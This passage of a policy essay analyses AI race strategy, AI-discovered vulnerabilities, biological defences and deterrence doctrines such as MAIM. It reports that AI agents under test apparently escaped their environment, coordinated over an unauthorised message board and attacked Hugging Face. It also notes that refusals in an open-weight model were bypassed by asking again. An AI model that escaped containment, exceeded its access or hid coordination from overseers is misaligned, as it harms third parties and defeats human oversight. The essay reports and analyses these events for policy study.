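The simulations aren't a perfect guide to real attacks, and neither model completed the hardest network. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and the model's built-in refusals are a weak barrier. In July, AISI's testers got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A long simulated attack with that model cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for an older closed model that got further.

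### The PHP flaws

Defenders had much less warning in October. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, let an attacker without a password run commands on a server. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to the technology site The Next Web. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that someone leaked them a day before the planned announcement.

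Attackers first tried to use the PHP2Shell flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, and mass activity followed soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a small team of maintainers had known about one of the bugs since 2024, so they could have acted much sooner.

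Operators spent October 21, the day the PHP fixes were released, working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers ran outdated versions. Five days later, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a further flaw that would get no emergency fix.

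So many serious flaws were found in October that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He also expected the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The optimistic and pessimistic readings of October are compatible, since the PHP project fixed its flaws within days of the first known attack, but a project can respond to only so many emergencies at once.

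### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in an encryption method can take far longer to repair than a flaw in a program, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it. Defenders are best off finding such a flaw before anyone depends on the method.

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a piece of software. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to break, for example, would take only 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and the designers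 withdrew HAWK the next day. It had not yet been deployed, so no one had to replace it.

Cryptographic weaknesses that came to light in December may be harder to deal with. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found them, and the companies had told the US government. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

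Since the companies have published no details, outsiders can't tell which systems are affected or how long repairs would take. Past experience suggests they could be slow. The American standards agency began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, and the government's target for moving its own systems over was 2035. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser points out in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that secrecy gives defenders time only until somebody else makes the same discovery. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

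The table estimates the defence gap in each case, counting from the earliest known date on which someone could have attacked.

| Case | Discovery | Disclosure | Repair | Defence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | Many by April 7 | To maintainers, in batches | 629 of 5,087 by November 2 | About 7 months so far for the older unfixed flaws |
| HAWK | Before July 28 | July 28 | Withdrawn July 29 | None for users |
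| PHP flaws | One by 2024; attacks from October 17 | Leaked a day early | October 21 | At least 4 days; longer on servers without the update |
| December cryptographic weaknesses | Not public | To the government; no public details | None announced | Unknown |

The gap of about seven months for the open-source flaws applies to an actor that had a model like Mythos Preview from the start, while the gap began in November for an actor that had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The PHP estimate is a minimum, because a careful attacker could have used the flaws earlier without anyone noticing.

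### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

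Early accounts of the attack on Hugging Face mentioned one or two agents, but about 700 had attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had used a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files as they tried to get past a common hacking test.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had suitable monitoring but had not applied it to its tests of its agents' hacking skills. It now plans to restrict network access in its research systems, add alerts, and monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work.

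The incident prompted calls for a slowdown. It is also a warning about detection, because defenders can't respond properly to an attack if they don't know its size. The investigation covered events up to July 13, and the outside findings appeared six weeks later, on August 26. OpenAI gave the investigators access and published its own account. If a secretive state programme had lost control of its agents, or sent them deliberately, the victim would have had to work out the scale of the attack from its own records.

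### Why biology is slower

In most of the 2026 cases, someone could write a software fix in days and send it over the internet. Defences against a new pathogen are physical, and each step takes longer.

Covid-19 shows how long defences can take to prepare, even when almost everyone is trying to help. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain was the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, on December 2, almost eleven months after the sequence came out. Trials took up most of that time. Manufacturing billions of doses and getting them to people took much longer, and many poor countries waited well into 2021 for substantial supplies. AI could shorten the design stage further, but that would save only days.

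Delay also does more harm in biology than in software. If infections double every five days, a month's delay in detecting an outbreak means 64 times as many cases. A software flaw doesn't usually spread by itself, although self-copying malware can. An operator can also disconnect a vulnerable server until a fix is ready. People can isolate too, but a society can't shut down its hospitals, farms and water supply while it waits for a vaccine.

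The attacker also faces physical delays. It needs a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and it can't test a pandemic in secret the way it can test an exploit on its own computer. AI advice makes some of this work easier but doesn't remove the delays, so a dangerous biological capability may take longer to spread than a hacking tool. That could give defenders more time, but biological defences also take longer to prepare.

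The most useful biological defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Good masks, air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. A government could stockpile masks years before an attack, but it can't stockpile a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet. If a reusable mask costs $20, a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $1 billion. Factories would still need time to make the masks, and workers would need to have them before the outbreak arrived.

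## The case for getting there first

Work on defences that take years to build has to start before a hostile actor gains the capability they guard against. Some people conclude that a responsible actor should reach each dangerous capability first, even if it has to hurry. They disagree about who that actor should be, whom it has to beat, and what it should do after winning.

### A national project

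Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of AI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American AI companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a state-backed effort. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. The companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do now. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

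One of his reasons is the risk of theft. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal a company's model weights if it made this its top priority. He also doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon ever built. And he thinks that competing companies would all rush, while a merged project could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. It might pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute to alignment research. A country two years ahead would have time for this, but he expects that a country only two months ahead would skip the pause.

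Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal only once an American victory is certain. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar project at the top of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) noted that both parties were keen to outcompete China, while neither the Trump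 administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. These positions fit poorly with Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on a government willing to slow down once it is ahead.

### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He gives this as a reason not to pause AI development, though he does want to slow it down. He denies that he is calling for a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He hopes that a careful company at the frontier will attract staff and customers, and that its competitors will then copy its practices. He concedes that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

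A country can slow its own AI development and stay ahead if it slows its rival's more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends tightening controls on chip exports, stopping Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and acting against distillation. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capabilities. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

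The paper's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview. If a Chinese developer had built an equivalent first, China's government would have had early access to a system that can find and combine flaws in American infrastructure. Anthropic also cites Chinese developers' weaker safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests using a common method of getting around refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with a lead. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

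*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that being authoritarian at home doesn't make a country a threat to others. Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. But an American lead would do little to protect them, because the second-best AI in the world is good enough for a government to watch its citizens.

Amodei has suggested a more active remedy. As Corr (2025) describes it in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, democracies would reward autocracies with the benefits of AI for not attacking them, then use AI to get information past the censors so that Chinese citizens could push for reform themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him as wanting to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though it also reports that he rules out mass surveillance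 and propaganda at home. China's rulers could reasonably take this as a plan to remove them, which would give them a strong reason to catch up.

### Smarter models for defence

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. The attacker could be a criminal, a state or an AI system pursuing its own objectives, so the argument doesn't depend on beating any particular country. He thinks defenders have a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available, and that they will later need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent protections that don't exist yet.

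The argument is most convincing for attacks that unfold faster than people can react. If hundreds of coordinated agents are breaking into a network, another AI system may be the only thing quick enough to stop them. The argument is weaker for software repairs, because maintainers already can't keep up with the flaws that AI finds. A better model would reduce the backlog if it wrote fixes that maintainers could accept with little checking, but would add to it if it only found more flaws. In biology, smarter models could speed up vaccine design, but design is already the fast part of developing a vaccine.

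A stronger defensive model is also a stronger weapon for anyone who steals or matches it. Others took about seven months to catch up with Mythos Preview. If defenders don't finish their work before others catch up, they need a still better model to deal with attackers who now have the old one, and that model can be stolen or matched too.

Pachocki doesn't think his argument justifies a race, and he calls racing at all costs "absurd". He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and he reports that this method is becoming less reliable. A system that guards hospitals and power grids needs deep access to them, so a hidden fault in it could do enormous damage.

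### The pivotal act

An older proposal is more explicit about how the winner would end the danger. The first project that can control a very powerful AI would take a decisive action to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the term "pivotal act" for this. His usual example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offers it as a measure of how powerful the system would have to be, not as an actual plan.

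The appeal is that the first project's AI would only have to do one enormous job safely. It wouldn't need good values in every respect, and humanity could take its time over the rest. Aschenbrenner comes close to this idea when he says the national project should be able to shut down rogue superintelligences that result from other people's carelessness.

But destroying another country's chips is an attack on that country, and several of these countries have nuclear weapons. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that merely planning such an attack would do harm, because everyone else would have reason to fear the planners and less reason to cooperate with them. The project would also have to trust its system with an operation it could never rehearse.

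### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

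Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams then settle on

s = min(1, μ ÷ (n × e))

Suppose every team has chosen s and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s × e, so this raises its expected payoff by ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and winning is now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ ÷ (n × e).

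With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The teams would do better if they could trust each other. Two teams with e = 1 each expect a payoff of 0.25, which is a 50 percent chance of winning times a 50 percent chance that the AI works. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5. But if one then cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 60 percent and its payoff to 0.54, so both are tempted to cheat.

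The model offers some support for a national project, because merging companies reduces n, the number of competing teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result, in which an industry with more competitors puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. But this support assumes that the merger doesn't raise e, the bitterness of the rivalry. Five teams with e = 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.4. If they merge into three and e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.33. Telling the public that defeat would mean the end of freedom may be an effective way to get a national project funded, but it also raises e.

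### When everyone can see who is ahead

The best formal argument for having one actor ahead comes from the version in which every team knows every capability. Call the top team's lead over the second team Δ. This is a lead in capability, and the model doesn't convert it into months. The top team always wins, with a safety level of

s = min(1, Δ ÷ e)

To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gives up when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ ÷ e.

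If e = 1, a leader 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. A leader 0.5 ahead can choose 0.5, and one a full point ahead can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than lose, but a leader that keeps its safety level no higher than Δ also stays ahead of such a team, even if that team takes no precautions.

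The model supports having a large lead but not racing to get one, since a team that gets ahead by cutting its own safety gains nothing. On average, teams face more danger when they know each other's capabilities, because chance usually puts the top two close together. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is a third of a point, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams lack this knowledge. Knowing reduces the danger only when the lead is more than half a point, which happens a quarter of the time.

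Secrecy does not help in every newer model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. If the danger is moderate, racing and going slowly can both be stable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a game of this kind, hidden capabilities make it harder for both firms to stay slow. Knowing a rival's strength is useful when the firms have a shared restraint to check on, which the 2013 model lacks.

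The 2013 model also stops once the first AI is built, so the losers' recklessness has no effect. In reality, the second team finishes a few months later. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), being behind leads to less safe choices, so a lead that lets one developer be careful may make the developer behind it more dangerous. The players' choices also depend on how risky unsafe development is. If players can only commit in advance to being always safe or always unsafe, both choose unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 percent. Above 92 percent both choose safe, and in between either outcome is stable. Convincing a rival that the danger is real might therefore help as much as staying ahead of that rival.

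### Three dangers of racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues published the fullest case against a race. They warn that the United States might lose, that the race might start a war, and that people might lose control of the winning AI.

Even on Aschenbrenner's account, the United States could lose the race. He wrote in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and that it might build larger data centres. An American sprint that provoked a Chinese one could leave the United States worse off than before.

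As for war, Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would push states to automate their armies and perhaps their nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. They think a weaker state losing ground might find such a system especially attractive. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would also make that dispute more dangerous. A state might even attack a rival's AI programme to stop the rival from winning.

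On loss of control, they quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival. In the racing model, these officials would have an e of 1 or more, meaning they consider a rival's victory at least as bad as a disaster.

They also list the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to care about safety after winning, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States, as in the AI-enabled coups that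 Davidson and his co-authors describe.

Supporters of an American lead can answer that most of these dangers come from a close race. Both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that developers cut corners when a rival is close behind, and the formula for known capabilities supports this. But American models are only a few months ahead now. To extend that lead to 24 months, the United States would have to act in full view of a nuclear-armed rival. If export controls raise Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 while the resentment they cause raises e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4.

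Rendall and colleagues would rather states shared safety research, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research is like raising μ in the racing model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a firm probably gives up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety when μ is higher. With e = 1, doubling μ to 2 raises the safety level from 0.5 to complete safety for two teams, and from 0.2 to 0.4 for five.

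Ordinary safety rules may slow a leader very little. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that meant 2 percent slower progress, the United States would lose about 15 days over two years, far less than it would lose from a six-month pause.

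### Whether China is racing

The case for a sprint is weaker if nobody else is sprinting. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a stake in whether China is seen as racing. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

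Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Anthropic considers China highly motivated, pointing to tens of billions of dollars in state money for AI and chips, and to military strategists who hope AI will help China's armed forces overtake America's. This is good evidence that China wants a strong AI industry and a modern army, but not that it is rushing to build superintelligence.

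Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. He expected that to change as the technology advanced, and urged the United States to prepare for an all-out Chinese effort. A publicly announced Manhattan Project for AGI would be likely to provoke such an effort.

For defenders, China's intentions matter less than how far its AI companies are behind the frontier. A Chinese company that releases open-weight models a few months behind will spread dangerous capabilities quickly, even if its government isn't trying to win the AI race. A national race against China would also do little about model theft, or about an American company that hides its best system.

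### What a leader would have to do

Suppose a careful developer reaches a dangerous capability first, spends six months making sure it can control the system, and then needs nine months to repair the flaws the system can find. The work takes 15 months. A follower 24 months behind would arrive too late to exploit the flaws. One 12 months behind could exploit them for 3 months, and one 6 months behind could do so for 9. A follower only 3 months behind would arrive while the leader was still checking its system, and could exploit the flaws for 12 months.

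Six months may be optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He hopes to gain that time through coordination. If the time had to come out of the United States' lead over China instead, it would use up most or all of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure, leaving little for building defences.

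The leader would also have to protect its lead while using it to slow down. Aschenbrenner worries most that China might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, which would wipe out the lead at once. A company also can't use its country's lead on its own. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The American companies would have to slow down together, either inside a merged project or under common rules.

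Even a long lead only delays others from getting the same capability. By the time they have it, the leader needs defences that work against all of them, which may be achievable for software but looks much harder for engineered pathogens. Without such defences, the leader has to keep others from getting the capability at all, by force or by agreement.

Aschenbrenner's deal is meant to secure that agreement. China would give up its chance of catching up in return for a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer the deal to a fight, but it fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Aschenbrenner would make the offer only once America was sure to win, when China would have the least reason to believe the promise.

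## The case for deterring a breakaway project

A government that doesn't believe its rival's promises can threaten to wreck the rival's AI project before it matures. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and that a state which knows this will hold back. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when the paper came out.

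If an American project came close to superintelligence, China would have reason to stop it whether or not the Americans could control the system. If they kept control, they might be able to dominate China. If they lost control, the system would threaten China as well as America's allies. The paper therefore argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, on the grounds that it would typically end in extreme escalation.

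The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the other. Under MAIM, the threatened attack would target a rival's AI project and come before the rival had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

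### From spying to missile strikes

Sabotage starts with espionage, since an attacker has to know what to target. Insiders could then tamper with training data or weights, and hackers could covertly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges until researchers exposed it in 2010, is a precedent for such covert attacks.

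If covert sabotage failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. It could then escalate to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but they want rivals to know that such strikes are possible. In the worst case, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The paper sets several conditions for keeping deterrence stable. Governments should discuss the steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war. They need cyberweapons good enough to stop a project without missiles. They should build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for dominance.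 TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the same case for a general audience, adds that the United States must declare openly that destabilising projects will provoke retaliation.

### Why a weaker state might attack early

War destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be a peaceful deal that leaves both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's deal.

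Suppose two states share a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. A benefit that arrives next period is worth nine-tenths as much as the same benefit today, so the whole flow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. One state has an AI project that will mature next period. If the weaker state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything and pays a cost of 1:

value of fighting now = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

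If it waits, its chance of winning drops to, say, 30 percent. Fighting would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the leader will concede at most 2, which is worth 1.8 today. The leader could also give up its entire share of the current period's flow, but that brings the weaker state's total to only 2.8:

value of waiting = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The weaker state fights, even though an equal split would have given each side 5. To prevent the war, the leader would have to promise to concede at least 3.3 next period. It would be able to give that much, but the weaker state knows that the leader would have no reason to give more than 2 once its project had matured.

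The result changes if the weaker state doubts that the project will work. If the project fails and the balance of power stays even, the weaker state can still get 4 next period, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The weaker state then does better by fighting only if the project has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy other states. A government that thought each was 60 percent likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance of all three at about 22 percent, so in the example it would wait.

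The weaker state's choice also depends on how much war would harm it. With the original odds, it prefers to wait if that harm is greater than 4, and a nuclear war would do far more harm than that.

Sabotage could also replace war as the first move if it uses few resources. Suppose an attempt uses resources worth 0.2 to the weaker state and has an even chance of ending the project, which would leave the two states with 5 each. If it fails, the weaker state can still fight, which is worth 4. Trying sabotage first is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 4.3, more than fighting immediately. This supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's view that sabotage can take the place of war, but in this example war still follows half the time.

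### The American nuclear monopoly

The state that is ahead can also be tempted to start a preventive war. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) find that war is unlikely overall, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The United States did not go to war to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949.

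Some Americans wanted to protect the country's atomic monopoly by force. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. President Truman never adopted the idea. The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds, since the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. When American officials reviewed their strategy in 1950, they rejected preventive war partly because they didn't think atomic attacks alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

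Stalin knew much more about the American bomb programme than the Americans knew about his. He had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Hiroshima showed everyone that the bomb worked. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. A preventive strike timed by that estimate would have come years too late.

The Baruch Plan was an attempt to solve the problem by agreement. It failed partly because Stalin feared being outvoted, and partly because the two sides couldn't agree on who would go first. The Americans would have kept their bombs until an international agency controlled nuclear technology everywhere, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States was still armed. The Soviets proposed instead to ban and destroy existing bombs first and settle inspections later. Each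 plan left one side exposed for a time and dependent on the other's good faith. Stalin's own bomb project was already under way, and he had little reason to give it up in exchange for an American promise to disarm later.

### Seeing the project in time

American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching radioactive dust in paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, according to an essay from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute. There will probably be nothing like those filters for detecting superintelligence, the essay argues. Even the developer may not be sure when its system has become superintelligent.

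Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI progress. American agencies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be an ordinary cloud computing project. Or they might miss a new model design that lets a Chinese developer get far ahead with the chips it already has. DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Governments also have a motive to spread false information that makes their own projects look less advanced.

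Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose one data centre in 50 houses a breakaway project, and analysts judge each site correctly 90 percent of the time. For every 50 sites, they'll flag an average of 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A government that attacks on the first alarm will probably hit the wrong place, but if it waits for better evidence it may be too late. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

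Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but they say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments will consider sabotage with or without the doctrine, so it is better for them to agree on warnings and inspections. This reply is reasonable if governments are that frightened, but if they aren't, a doctrine of preparing attacks on each other's data centres could create a new danger.

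### Where to draw the line

Deterrence is easier when everyone knows what will trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and that rivals couldn't monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the 2025 paper does name a red line, an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than research that people do with AI's help.

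The distinction between AI-assisted and autonomous research has become harder to apply as Anthropic and OpenAI hand more of their research to AI. Automation increases gradually, with no clear point at which one becomes the other. A foreign government would have to judge how much of a company's work still depends on people, which the company itself can only estimate.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a vague red line can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But a company could automate the rest of its research without anyone outside knowing, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

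Rapid progress would make deterrence even harder because rivals would have less time to act. Abecassis worries that recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. But in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, four months could be enough for three or more years' worth of progress. If spies took two months to notice an intelligence explosion, analysts took a month to confirm it, and leaders took another month to decide what to do, four months would pass before the first attack. Satellite images would also show nothing new if the explosion were driven by software.

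Governments could draw an earlier line to gain time, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, and use inspections to check that nobody crosses it. An earlier line would also cover more ordinary research, so more companies would cross it without meaning harm.

### Hidden and hardened projects

A frontier data centre is a large, fragile target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it holds billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gives off so much heat that a developer can't easily put it underground. The supply chains for advanced chips are vulnerable too, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block them for months or years.

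A developer can still make itself harder to stop. It could spread its work across many sites and keep copies of the weights in several places, so that if it lost one building, it would lose computing power but not the model. It could also disconnect its systems from the internet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

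Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money away from research, and that a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate has revealed its intentions. But companies also have innocent reasons to protect their systems, since the measures that keep out saboteurs also keep out thieves. MAIM requires that foreign states be able to get far enough into a project to damage it. A company might try to stop criminals while remaining vulnerable to a superpower's agencies, but that would leave its weights exposed to the thieves with the most resources.

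### Whether the threat is enough

A state that expects sabotage may still pursue an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, because the state loses the project either way.

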